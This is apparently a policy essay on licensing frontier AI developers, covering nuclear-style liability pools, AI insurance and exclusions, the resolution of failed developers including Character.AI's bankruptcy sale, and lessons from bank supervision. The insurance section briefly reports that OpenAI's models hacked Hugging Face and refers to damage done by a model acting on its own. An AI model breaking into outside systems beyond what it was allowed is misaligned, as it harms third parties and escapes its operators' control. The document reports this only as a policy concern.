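The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives American nuclear plants two layers of cover and caps their owners' liability. The owner of each site buys $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more than that, all owners in the scheme contribute up to $158 million afterward for each of their reactors. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), contributions for the 95 reactors would come to about $15 billion, bringing the total cover to $15.5 billion. A 5 percent surcharge could raise that total to about $16.3 billion.

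If an accident caused $5 billion of damage, for example, the site's insurer would pay the first $500 million and reactor owners would owe about $47 million per reactor toward the rest. A company with 20 reactors would pay almost $950 million for an accident that might have happened at a competitor's plant. Owners therefore have a strong reason to care how well other companies run their reactors.

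Once the two layers run out, the owners owe nothing more, and Congress has promised to consider further relief. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* explains that this cap on the owners' liability helped encourage private investment in nuclear power.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because victims or taxpayers bear any losses above it, and the industry pays nothing for that protection. The cap is low compared with the losses from the worst accidents. In 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation for the Fukushima accident would total about ¥7.9 trillion (then roughly $70 billion), excluding the cost of cleaning up the land and the reactors.

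Defenders reply that unlimited liability is worth little if the owner would go bankrupt before paying all the claims. Under the pool, victims can draw on the whole industry's money, and after a serious accident they don't have to prove that the owner was negligent. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that the subsidy was worth only about $600,000 a year per reactor, but that figure depends on severe accidents being very rare.

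The defense is much weaker for AI, because the largest developers could pay far more than a cap the size of the nuclear industry's would require. The table again uses the example of a developer with $100 billion of assets and a 0.1 percent annual chance of causing $1 trillion of damage.

| Rule | Most that victims could collect | Expected annual payment by the developer and its insurer |
|---|---|---|
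| No requirement | $100 billion | $100 million |
| $2 billion of insurance | $102 billion | $102 million |
| $20 billion of insurance | $120 billion | $120 million |
| $20 billion of insurance, with liability capped at that amount | $20 billion | $20 million |
| Enough money to pay for everything | $1 trillion | $1 billion |

Copying the nuclear cap would leave this developer with less reason to be careful than it would have with no insurance. A cap would make more sense for a developer with few assets.

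The pool is a better idea to borrow. If six developers shared a $20 billion pool equally, each would owe up to $3.3 billion after an accident at any one of them, so each would have a reason to object if a competitor cut its security budget. But they would need a way to see one another's precautions without revealing trade secrets.

They would also need to agree on what counts as an accident. A reactor accident happens in one known place, but CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* points out that a defect in one model could cause losses at thousands of otherwise unrelated companies that use it. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what qualifies as an "AI incident". If a thousand hospitals each lost $5 million because of one faulty model, the pool's rules would have to specify whether that was one $5 billion accident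 or a thousand separate $5 million ones.

### Do insurers prevent accidents?

The best evidence that insurers can make firms safer comes from gas stations. Underground fuel tanks leak and pollute the water supply, and many states ran public funds that paid for the cleanup. Michigan ended its fund, so tank owners had to turn to private insurers. Yin, Kunreuther and White (2009), in *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort*, found that the change reduced leaks by more than 20 percent. In an article for the Cato Institute, they estimated that it prevented more than 3,000 leaks over eight years. Cleanups cost $125,000 on average, so Michigan saved about $400 million.

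Private insurers gave owners a financial reason to close or replace the tanks most likely to leak. A related paper, *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* (Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther, 2011), considers why fines don't work as well. Small firms can escape a fine by declaring bankruptcy, which is the judgment-proof problem again.

The Michigan study compared insurers that adjusted their prices to risk with a public fund that did not, so it doesn't show that insured companies are safer than uninsured ones. Insurers could learn from thousands of past leaks which tanks were likely to fail, but they have no such record for AI disasters.

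Insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers do much less to prevent harm than their supporters think. One reason is that if an insurer pays to find out how its customers can avoid accidents, a rival can then offer those safer customers a lower price. An insurer can also cut its costs by helping a customer avoid blame, for example by keeping damaging facts out of written records. That would make it harder for a supervisor to find those facts.

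The record of cyber insurance seems to support the doubters. According to CSIS, Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that insurers competed on price, asked few probing questions about security, and paid so many ransoms that they arguably financed the criminals. CSIS blames the insurers' inability to see inside their customers' systems and recommends using licensed private assessors. Its paper received funding from Fathom, a nonprofit that developed the idea of licensing such assessors.

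Insurers have been more demanding in the nuclear industry. American Nuclear Insurers employs engineers, inspects plants regularly and bases its prices partly on what they find. Trout thinks this is worthwhile for the insurer because it has no competitor for some of the cover that the law requires, so no other insurer can benefit from its work. Even Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialized insurers can be effective. But nuclear plants also have resident government inspectors, so it is hard to tell how much of their safety is due to the insurer.

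Insurers also have a mixed record of pricing disasters they have never seen. Trout concludes from four case studies that they do fairly well once they know a danger exists, even if the odds are very uncertain. They were almost completely unprepared for terrorism before September 2001 and for the business closures of the Covid-19 pandemic. Governments did not foresee those events either. Some AI disasters are known dangers, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon, but others may not have occurred to anyone yet.

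### What insurers cover and exclude

If a license required a large policy today, there would be too few insurers to provide it. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though Semafor noted that accounts of the figure differed. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion settlement with authors. Anthropic also warns in its IPO filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can cover, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*.

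Ordinary business insurers are withdrawing cover for AI risks. A standard exclusion for generative AI became available to them in January 2026, and more than 60 insurers asked state regulators that year for permission to exclude AI risks. By April the regulators had approved more than 80 percent of the requests. One insurer's exclusion applies to any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a defendant could lose its cover merely because the plaintiff mentioned AI. Not every insurer with permission will use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to.

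A few specialists sell policies written for AI, but the limits are small. Armilla offers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million. Many older policies neither mention AI nor exclude it, and the insurers that sold them may not have charged for the risk. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, which takes the figure from *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a July 2026 report by AIUC and others, including researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the report's summary on the site of the research program MATS, limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry coordinates.

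OpenAI's standard terms limit what it owes a business customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous 12 months, except for some copyright claims. Those terms can't bind outsiders such as Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models hacked in July. Hugging Face asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power to strengthen the wider community's defenses, and OpenAI had not agreed when CSIS published its paper. Security executives who reviewed the incident advised companies to check how their cyber insurance policies define a "user". If the word means only an employee or contractor, the policy might not pay for damage done by a model acting on its own.

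Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, another insurance scholar, argued in May 2026 that concerns about insuring AI would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already pay some claims and specialists are entering the market, as they did for cyberattacks. That seems plausible for common losses, such as those from a chatbot's bad advice. It is much less plausible for catastrophes, which ordinary policies exclude if they involve war, radiation or the failure of critical infrastructure.

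### Proposals to require cover

The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, by Weil and his co-authors, recommends combining strict liability for some AI harms, so victims would not have to prove negligence, with mandatory insurance for some uses of AI. To address the risk of disasters too large to insure, it also recommends that courts be able to award more punitive damages in smaller cases.

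Punitive damages could partly fill the gap in Shavell's formula by charging a company for the disaster before it happened. Suppose courts expected one $1 trillion disaster for every 1,000 small incidents of a certain kind, and the developer could pay only $100 billion of it. Adding $900 million to the damages in each small case would cover the other $900 billion on average. But judges would be guessing how many small incidents there are per disaster, and the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm. Courts could therefore seldom award $900 million for an incident that did $10 million of damage.

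*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) follows the nuclear model more closely. Developers alone would be liable for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have, even without proof of negligence. Their liability would be capped, and they would have to insure against it.

The 2025 article proposes requiring insurance only from the few frontier developers, and only for named catastrophic risks, but each would carry at least about $2 billion in coverage. The insurer could not exclude biological weapons or infrastructure failures and would need a strong credit rating. Trout warns against a broader rule that would require perhaps $100 million in coverage from many companies and let insurers choose their exclusions, because insurers would exclude the catastrophes and learn about the other risks by waiting for claims.

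Trout would also bar a developer from using a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for years, and OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered them. A captive can reserve money for claims, but it won't challenge its parent's judgment of the risks. A minimum asset requirement alone has the same weakness.

Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that a few would offer policies of up to several hundred million dollars, for annual premiums of 6 to 10 percent of the limit. Insurers might not offer policies much above $500 million. At those rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. An insurer charging 6 percent is pricing the policy as if it might have to pay the full limit about once every 17 years, mostly because it is so uncertain about the risk.

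To get around the shortage, Trout would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would force insurers to provide the cover jointly. Mutuals have a good record of preventing losses, and this one could borrow engineers from its members. But a mutual owned by six developers would be funded largely with their own money, and its inspectors would work for the companies they inspected. Members would still have a reason to watch one another, because each would have to help pay for the others' accidents.

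The government would still have to help cover larger disasters. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by AIUC and others, outlines a nuclear-style arrangement with about $500 million of private cover, an industry pool in the low tens of billions, and public money above that. Trout suggests that the government charge developers a premium for the part no insurer will take, and spend it on safety. In the earlier example, a charge of $900 million a year would make the developer pay for the full expected harm. If the chance of disaster were 0.01 percent rather than 0.1 percent, the right charge would be $90 million, and nobody knows which probability is closer to the truth.

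Yoshua Bengio has also called for compulsory insurance on the nuclear model, but lawmakers have shown more interest in other tools. The bills in Ohio, California and Congress that CSIS discusses, and a new law in Connecticut, concern private assessors or auditors and don't require developers to carry insurance. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act don't require it either. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for compulsory insurance of high-risk AI systems. The European Commission left it out of the liability directive it proposed in 2022, then withdrew the directive in 2025.

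### What a license could require

A first license might require a developer to buy $500 million of catastrophe cover from an outside insurer, about as much as Trout thinks the market could supply, and to take a share in an industry pool of perhaps $20 billion. The developer would stay liable for anything above that. In the trillion-dollar example, the policy would add only $500,000 a year to the expected payment, so the main reason to require it would be the insurer's inspections. The required cover could rise as insurers learned more, and it would need to vary with a company's size because a fixed premium is a greater burden on small developers.

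The insurer's work should help the public supervisor. Reddy suggests that insurers assess a developer's internal governance, monitoring and deployment safeguards as a whole, which is much of what examiners would study. A license could require the insurer to give examiners its inspection reports and to explain any large change in the premium. Otherwise an insurer that knew a developer's security was failing might raise the premium without telling anyone why.

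An insurer that could cancel the policy at will could in effect revoke the license. It might cancel because the developer refused to fix a dangerous weakness, or for reasons unrelated to the developer, such as losses on hurricane coverage. The law could require 90 days' notice and let the developer rely temporarily on the pool or a cash deposit. If the developer still had no insurer after that, the supervisor should decide whether to restrict its work.

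## What should happen when a licensed developer fails or loses its license?

A developer that runs out of money still has its models. Someone has to protect the weights from theft, keep the service running for customers who rely on it, and deal with AI agents that may be halfway through a job and hold passwords to customers' systems. The same problems arise when a developer loses its license for misconduct, even if it has plenty of money.

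The people best able to handle a failing developer's model weights may leave first. Baker Donelson, a law firm, observes that distressed companies have often cut security spending and staff. Such cuts can also make the weights harder to sell, because the law protects a trade secret only if its owner took reasonable steps to keep it secret. Another law firm, Spencer Fane, thinks a failed AI company's most valuable assets may be its internal chats, code records and emails, since other developers could train on them. At a frontier developer, those records would also contain training methods and descriptions of security weaknesses.

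Agents should be easier to stop, provided someone still controls the computers they run on. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a work of design fiction, describes agents on a blockchain that freeze when their wallets are empty and restart whenever anyone adds money. Most real agents depend on a company's servers, so switching off the servers would stop them, but it might leave a customer's software update unfinished.

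### Character.AI's bankruptcy auction

Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. Families had sued it after teenagers died by suicide or harmed themselves. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026).

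An American bankruptcy court can let a company sell its assets "free and clear" of earlier claims, so that the buyer doesn't inherit the company's debts. The company normally takes the highest bid, but it can choose a lower one that is more likely to go through, because the standard phrase is "higher or otherwise better offers", as in Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). Sales move quickly because the assets lose value with delay.

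A company called Smirks and Pangs made the opening bid of $10 million for Character.AI's app, models and user accounts. The company was one day old when Character.AI chose it, and the contract named no parent or investors, according to Constantin (2026), in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. Character.AI later disclosed that a New York investment firm was backing the bid. By comparison, a buyer seeking control of an American bank must generally give regulators 60 days' notice.

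Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale of Character.AI's assets. The sale covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Users had discussed suicide and eating disorders with the chatbots, and the buyer would not have had to honor requests to delete those chats. The states had earlier set nine conditions for protecting the data, but the draft contract included none of them (Rijo, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*, 2026). The signed version added promises about consent and age checks, but they lapsed when the sale closed (Rijo, *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

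Smirks and Pangs won the bankruptcy auction for Character.AI's app and ongoing business with a bid of more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney agreed to pay another $20 million, mainly for a license to some of the company's intellectual property. Character.AI's *Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) says that the buyer will not receive any accounts or data of users under 18. It will receive adults' chats so that those users can keep using the service. The court planned to consider the sales on December 7 and 8.

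Leaving out the minors' accounts meets one of the states' main objections, but the sale still includes the models, and the states had also asked the court to exclude those trained on the most sensitive data. Jones (2026) explains in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* that deleting a chat doesn't remove what a model learned from it, and that the Federal Trade Commission has made companies destroy models built on improperly obtained data.

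### Why a frontier developer would be harder to sell

Bankruptcy courts have ways to protect privacy. In this case, the court can restrict or block the sale of user data, and an independent ombudsman advises it (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). In 2025, the buyers of 23andMe's genetic data accepted new limits on its use, according to Bloomberg Law's *23andMe Co-Founder, Former CEO Wins Auction for Genetic Data* (2025).

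No official has the job of telling a bankruptcy court whether a bidder could protect a frontier model from a foreign intelligence service. The auction could also leak secrets, because serious bidders expect to inspect what they are buying. The government can review a sale to a foreign buyer and block it on national security grounds. When a Chinese company bought the bankrupt battery maker A123 Systems in 2013, an American firm took the military contracts. But an American buyer would not face that review, even if its security were poor.

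A firm license would help when a failed developer's model weights are sold, since the buyer would need one before it could use them. Congress would still have to adjust bankruptcy law, which generally forbids an agency to revoke a license just because the holder is bankrupt. In 2003 the Supreme Court held that the Federal Communications Commission could not cancel a bankrupt phone company's licenses for missed payments. An AI statute should therefore let officials act when a developer can no longer protect its models, regardless of its debts. Congress could also keep developers out of ordinary bankruptcy, as it does with banks.

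### How banks plan to fail

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest American banks to write resolution plans, which explain how to close or transfer a failing firm without wider harm. Each bank identifies its critical operations, such as processing payments, whose sudden stop would hurt people outside the bank, and explains how they would continue while the owners lost their money. For example, a healthy bank might buy one of the failing bank's businesses while another business winds down over several months.

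The plan also lists which subsidiary employs the key staff, which contracts they depend on, and where the records are. Collecting this information during a crisis could take weeks.

If the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) both find that a bank's resolution plan isn't credible, they can demand a new one. A bank that doesn't fix its plan can face higher capital requirements or limits on its growth, and if the plan still isn't fixed after two more years, the regulators can make the bank sell businesses. In April 2016 they rejected the plans of five banks, including Wells Fargo. Wells Fargo's second plan was still inadequate, so in December they barred it from buying nonbank companies or setting up new foreign banking units. It produced an acceptable plan the next spring.

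The bank failures of 2023 were a harder test. Silicon Valley Bank's customers withdrew $42 billion on March 9 and tried to withdraw another $100 billion the next day, when officials closed the bank. The bank had filed its first resolution plan with the FDIC only three months earlier. The FDIC couldn't find a buyer that weekend, so it ran the bank itself and, with the government's approval, guaranteed every deposit, including those above the insurance limit. About two weeks later, the FDIC agreed to sell most of the business. It first estimated the cost at $20 billion.

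Customers got their money on Monday mainly because the FDIC had the legal power to run the bank and enough cash to back its promises. A better plan might have produced a buyer sooner. In 2024 the FDIC began requiring large banks to show that they could quickly give bidders the necessary information.

Credit Suisse, which collapsed the same month, had a much more developed plan. Swiss officials feared that using it would cause a wider crisis, so they arranged a takeover by UBS with government guarantees instead. An international review later concluded that the plan would have been a workable alternative. Officials may therefore refuse to use a good plan if they have never used one before.

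### Money to close a reactor

The NRC requires nuclear plant owners to show that they will be able to pay for dismantling their plants. Most owners build up a fund in an outside trust, where they can't spend it on anything else, and report on it every two years. The funds can still fall short. After markets fell in 2008, the NRC asked the owners of 18 plants how they would cover apparent shortfalls.

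The FirstEnergy subsidiary that owned the Davis-Besse nuclear plant filed for bankruptcy in 2018. The plant kept running under the same safety rules, and the reorganized company needed the consent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to take over the license. Creditors could negotiate over who owned the reactor, but the NRC had to approve any new owner.

### A resolution plan for an AI developer

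Suppose Calder, the hypothetical developer with 3,000 employees, loses its main investor and has four months of cash left. Its license requires it to tell the supervisor when its cash falls below six months of spending, so the supervisor already knows.

On the first day, an administrator whom the supervisor approved in advance takes over from the chief executive. The administrator stops large training runs, blocks new copies of the weights, and tells customers that the service will continue for at least 90 days. Calder must have rehearsed these steps, because a court order is useless if the only engineers who know how to lock the weights have resigned.

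The law should allow the administrator to preserve, sell or close the business, but not to remove a model's safeguards or train a more capable model. Without these limits, officials who wanted a model for surveillance could get it by taking over its developer.

Calder's security and safety staff have contracts promising a bonus if they stay for six months. The money comes from a trust, partly because bankruptcy law tightly restricts retention bonuses for senior executives. The cloud company that runs Calder's models has agreed to continue for 90 days as long as the administrator pays. The plan also lists who owns each part of Calder's systems. Morgan Lewis (2026) warns that ownership can be hard to work out in a bankruptcy, since an AI company's own code and data may depend on other companies' data, software and infrastructure.

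Only licensed developers may bid for the weights, but anyone can bid for the brand or the office furniture. Bidders for the weights test the models on Calder's computers, and only the winner sees the training methods. Users can delete their chats before the transfer, and the buyer is bound by Calder's privacy promises.

If no suitable buyer appears, the administrator moves customers to other services and deletes the weights, except for one offline copy kept for two years in case investigators need it. Creditors would object to destroying an asset, but a frontier model's commercial value falls quickly, so the loss from deleting it would shrink each month. Deletion works only if nobody else has a copy. As the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) points out, a developer can't shut down systems that other people have built on leaked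 or published weights.

The plan needs money that Calder can't spend on anything else. The table gives a rough estimate.

| Cost | Assumption | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for essential staff | 500 people for six months, at $1 million a year each | $250 million |
| Bonuses for staying | $400,000 each | $200 million |
| Keeping the service running | A loss of $2 million a day for 90 days | $180 million |
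| Guarding weights and records | Two years at $40 million a year | $80 million |
| Vetting buyers and moving customers | One-time cost | $40 million |
| Total | | $750 million |

The third row assumes the service costs $6 million a day and customers still pay $4 million. If they all stopped paying, the total would rise to $1.11 billion. Calder could build up the fund over three years and buy a bank guarantee for the rest in the meantime. It should keep this money separate from its insurance for harm to others, or victims' claims could use up the money meant for guarding the weights.

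### Could officials afford to revoke a license?

A threat to close a company is weak if officials couldn't accept the consequences. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen stopped auditing public companies in 2002 after a jury convicted it of obstructing the Enron investigation. The firm collapsed, leaving only four large accounting firms, and the Supreme Court overturned the conviction three years later. When prosecutors investigated one of the remaining four, KPMG, over illegal tax shelters, they settled without a trial.

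There are few frontier AI developers, and one's failure could spread through its suppliers and lenders. Axios (2025) quotes the investor Paul Kedrosky, who thinks an OpenAI crisis could mean that "this whole interlocking structure just freezes solid." Companies may also try to make others depend on them. Leicht's *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* compares OpenAI's ambitions with those of the British East India Company, which Britain rescued in the 1770s because it thought it couldn't do without the company.

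Customers may depend less on a developer than its investors do. When Anthropic had to withdraw its two most advanced models in June 2026, users did without them for nearly three weeks, though they still had Anthropic's older models and other companies' products. Some would find a permanent change much harder. A hospital that had built its records system around one model, for example, might need months to test another.

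A good resolution plan would make the threat of revocation more credible, because officials could take the license from the company's managers and owners without cutting off its customers. But the new operator might have to be one of the company's few competitors, which would leave even fewer developers.

The government could take over the developer instead. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, propose turning the two companies into public laboratories if they fail financially. That would keep the models in use without strengthening a competitor. But their plan would also bring salaries into line with the civil service, which could drive away the people who protect the model weights. Nationalization would also give politicians direct control of the models, so Congress would have to limit how they used that control.

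### Caps on growth and training

Officials can also punish a company without closing it. In February 2018, after the scandal over accounts that customers had not requested, the Federal Reserve barred Wells Fargo from growing beyond the $1.95 trillion of assets it held at the end of 2017. The bank could keep lending and serving its customers, but it had to improve its board's oversight and its risk management before it could expand.

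The cap lasted until June 2025. JPMorgan Chase's assets grew by more than 70 percent in that time, so the penalty was expensive for Wells Fargo's shareholders and put pressure on managers every year. But it didn't produce quick results. In 2021 another regulator fined the bank $250 million, partly for being slow to compensate customers it had harmed. The Fed also had to relax the cap in April 2020 so the bank could make more emergency loans to small businesses during the pandemic.

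Barring an AI developer from new frontier training would be better than capping its revenue or customers. A cap would miss the main danger, since a company can train a more powerful model without selling more. A comment on the forum post *A frontier AI company should shut down* suggests a similar voluntary step, in which a company would stop training bigger models but keep serving the ones it has.

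The bar would hurt the developer much faster than the cap hurt Wells Fargo. If the cost of a given level of AI performance keeps falling 13-fold a year, then after six months competitors could match the barred developer's model at a little over a quarter of the cost. The developer could reduce its costs somewhat without training a new model, but a seven-year bar would put it out of business. Researchers who wanted to work on new models might leave within weeks.

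Supervisors would therefore need to state exactly what would end the bar, such as passing two surprise security drills, and test the company as soon as it was ready. They should also allow the small amounts of training needed to repair a model's safeguards. If the company still failed the tests after several months, supervisors could bring in the administrator while the company had enough money and staff for an orderly transfer. Supervisors often wait longer, which would leave the administrator with less money and fewer staff.

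## Does continuous supervision work, and why does it turn lenient?

There is good evidence that supervision makes banks safer, mostly from cases in which some banks happened to get much more supervision than others. There is also good evidence that supervisors often find a problem and then do too little about it. An AI licensing system would depend heavily on examiners' judgment, so it could easily have the same weakness.

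### Two supervisors for 500 thrifts

In the early 1980s, regional offices called Federal Home Loan Banks supervised America's savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mostly made home loans. In September 1983 the office for Texas and four neighboring states moved from Little Rock to Dallas. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned instead of moving. The two field supervisors who remained divided almost 500 thrifts between them.

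*The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) used the move as a natural experiment. The office had moved mainly to be near a major airport, not because of anything the thrifts had done, and federally chartered thrifts followed the same rules everywhere. The study compared about 170 of these thrifts in the region with similar ones elsewhere, before and after the move.

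| Measure | Change at the thrifts that lost their supervisors, relative to others |
|---|---|
| Risky real estate investments | Up by about 7 percent of assets by the end of 1985 |
| Growth | 15 to 21 percent faster over about two years |
| Capital, as the thrifts reported it | Up by 0.2 to 0.4 percent of assets |
| Capital without accounting devices | Down by about 1 percent of assets |
| Odds of failure | About 30 percent higher |
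| Cost of a failure to the deposit insurer | Higher by at least 30 percent of the failed thrift's assets |

The thrifts were adding items such as goodwill to their capital, though these items couldn't absorb losses as real money could. An official who read only their reports would have thought the thrifts were getting safer.

The increase in risk stopped in early 1986, when 250 supervisors and examiners from other regions arrived for six weeks. Falling oil prices don't seem to explain the results, because thrifts in Arkansas, which produced little oil, also took more risk than those in neighboring Missouri. Similar commercial banks in the region, which had different supervisors, did not take more risk.

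The experiment compares normal supervision with almost none, so it can't show whether 15 examiners would do better than ten. Congress had also just allowed thrifts to make riskier loans, which gave them unusual opportunities to misbehave. The researchers estimate that 24 extra thrifts failed, costing the insurer about $5.4 billion. This estimate is rough because it relies on how often risky thrifts failed in other regions.

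### Banks that get extra attention

In *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance*, Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser (2016) compared banks across the Federal Reserve's 12 districts, whose boundaries date from the 1910s. A bank among the five largest in the St. Louis district might rank far lower in New York. The researchers found that the five largest banks in each district received more than twice the hours of supervision expected for their size, complexity and condition.

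They then matched these banks with similar ones that ranked lower in other districts. The banks that got more attention had 15 to 25 percent fewer bad loans and steadier earnings, but didn't grow more slowly or make less profit. A 20 percent increase in supervisors' hours was associated with a 9 to 10 percent drop in earnings volatility, which made a bank about as much safer as extra capital of 1.5 to 2 percent would.

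The largest banks in a district may also face weaker competition, and the researchers couldn't rule this out as part of the explanation. Their method excludes the very largest American banks because those banks have no close match.

Both studies concern risks that supervisors already understood. Before the Dallas office lost its staff, regulators knew that commercial property loans were riskier than mortgages. AI examiners have no comparable list of practices that reliably lead to disaster, so extra hours of examination might achieve less than in banking.

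### Strict and lenient examiners at the same bank

Since the 1990s, federal and state officials have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, usually every 12 or 18 months. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) used this schedule to compare federal and state officials. The calendar determines who comes next, so federal officials don't systematically see a bank when it is in worse shape.

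Federal officials were about twice as likely as state officials to downgrade a bank's rating, and state officials partly reversed these downgrades by upgrading more often. The gap between them was widest for the quality of management, where the rating depends most on judgment. It was larger in states where more banks failed, and a large gap at a bank predicted severe trouble there later.

According to American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?*, state regulators complained that two of the four researchers worked for the Fed. But the ratings are confidential, so outsiders couldn't have done the study alone.

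Correia, Luck and Verner (2025), in *Supervising Failing Banks*, used the same rotation to study the 2008 financial crisis, though two of them also work for the Fed. Banks that happened to get the stricter examiners early in the crisis were 3.2 percentage points more likely to fail, compared with an average failure rate of 3.4 percent, because supervisors closed more of them. Supervisors also closed them about a year sooner, which reduced the deposit insurer's losses by about 9 percent of the failed banks' assets. But strictly supervised banks lent less during the crisis, including to borrowers who were relatively unlikely to default.

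### Forbearance in the savings and loan crisis

Forbearance is a supervisor's choice not to act on a known breach or weakness. Around 1980, interest rates rose until many thrifts were paying depositors more than they earned on old mortgages. The government's insurance fund for thrifts couldn't afford to close all the insolvent ones. Officials lowered the capital requirement and permitted accounting that hid losses, hoping the thrifts would recover.

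Waiting to close insolvent thrifts gave their owners a reason to gamble. Suppose a thrift owes depositors $100 million but has assets worth $95 million. Closing it today would cost the insurer $5 million and leave the owners with nothing. If it stays open, the owners can make a bet with an even chance of raising the assets to $110 million or cutting them to $70 million. The owners would gain $10 million if they won, and the insurer would lose $30 million if they lost. The insurer's expected loss would triple to $15 million.

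More than 1,000 thrifts failed between 1986 and 1995, costing taxpayers roughly $124 billion. Politicians made some of the delays worse. In 1987, five senators who had received donations from Charles Keating, the owner of Lincoln Savings, met regulators about their examination of the thrift. Supervisors in San Francisco recommended seizing it, but their superiors in Washington took the case away from them. The government did not seize Lincoln until 1989, and the failure cost more than $2 billion.

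An AI developer that is running out of money could face a similar temptation. If it released a risky model early, a success might save the company, while the public would bear most of the harm from a disaster. Supervisors who gave it more time out of sympathy could make that gamble more likely.

### Silicon Valley Bank

When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, its supervisors had known about many of its problems for months. The Federal Reserve (2023) admitted in its own review that supervisors didn't fully appreciate how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and didn't do enough about the weaknesses they found. In August 2022 they rated its governance deficient. They also began drafting an agreement requiring improvements, but hadn't finished it when the bank failed seven months later. The failure cost the deposit insurance fund an estimated $16.1 billion, according to beSpacific.

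The reasons for the delay are disputed. PBS's *Fed faults Silicon Valley Bank executives, itself in bank failure* (2023) describes supervisors as unwilling to be hard on the bank's managers. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, also blamed policy set above the supervisors, which had changed under his predecessor. He wrote that "a shift in the stance of supervisory policy impeded effective supervision" (bankregblog, in *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*).

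Barr's successor, Michelle Bowman, commissioned another report. She thinks its early results support her own plans for changing how supervisors report problems, according to *Bowman calls for supervisory reform after preliminary SVB report* (Campbell, 2026). Both reviews may be right about some things, but the officials who commissioned or led them had policies to defend. An AI law could have a separate body investigate supervisory failures, as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents that the Federal Aviation Administration might have prevented.

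### Why supervisors go easy

Regulatory capture is a regulator's drift toward serving the firms it oversees instead of the public. The best-known explanation is the revolving door, in which examiners go easy on a company that might hire them. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that this makes state examiners lenient. It does seem to happen at the US patent office, where the economists Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann found in 2018 that examiners granted more patents to firms that later hired them. But an examiner can also impress a future employer by being tough and finding problems that others miss.

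Supervisors also turn lenient because they rely on the company's own information. Banks often revise their accounts after an examination, and a failing bank looks healthier than it is until an examiner challenges its figures. Correia and colleagues found that these revisions could explain up to half of the decline in a failing bank's capital over its last five years.

Examiners' sympathy for the firms they supervise is harder to measure. An examiner who has worked with the same managers for years may come to share their view of what is reasonable. The reluctance of Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors is consistent with such sympathy, but they may only have been responding to signals from Washington.

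The strongest explanation Agarwal and colleagues found for differences among the states was concern for the local economy. State officials were more lenient where unemployment was high, presumably because they feared that strict action would raise it further. States with fewer resources for supervision were also more lenient. Banning examiners from taking jobs at banks would address neither cause.

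### The narrowing of bank supervision in 2025 and 2026

American regulators have limited what bank examiners can do. In June 2025 the Fed stopped examining banks for "reputational risk", the danger that bad publicity will harm a bank. That October, two other regulators proposed confining most formal criticism to practices that could cause material financial harm. The Fed also announced it would cut its supervision staff in Washington by about 30 percent.

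In November 2025 the Fed changed its rating system so that a large bank could count as "well managed" even if one of its three ratings was deficient. By June 2026, about 80 percent of banks with more than $100 billion of assets had that status, a sharp increase from 2024 (Campbell, 2026, *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system*). At least some of the increase probably came from the new definition, since a bank with one deficient rating could now qualify without fixing anything.

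Bowman completed a reorganization of the Fed's supervision staff around core financial risks that month, according to PYMNTS's *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks* (2026). In October 2026 she announced a further overhaul that would divide supervision among five regions and raise the size at which banks face the Fed's tougher standards (Berry, 2026, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*).

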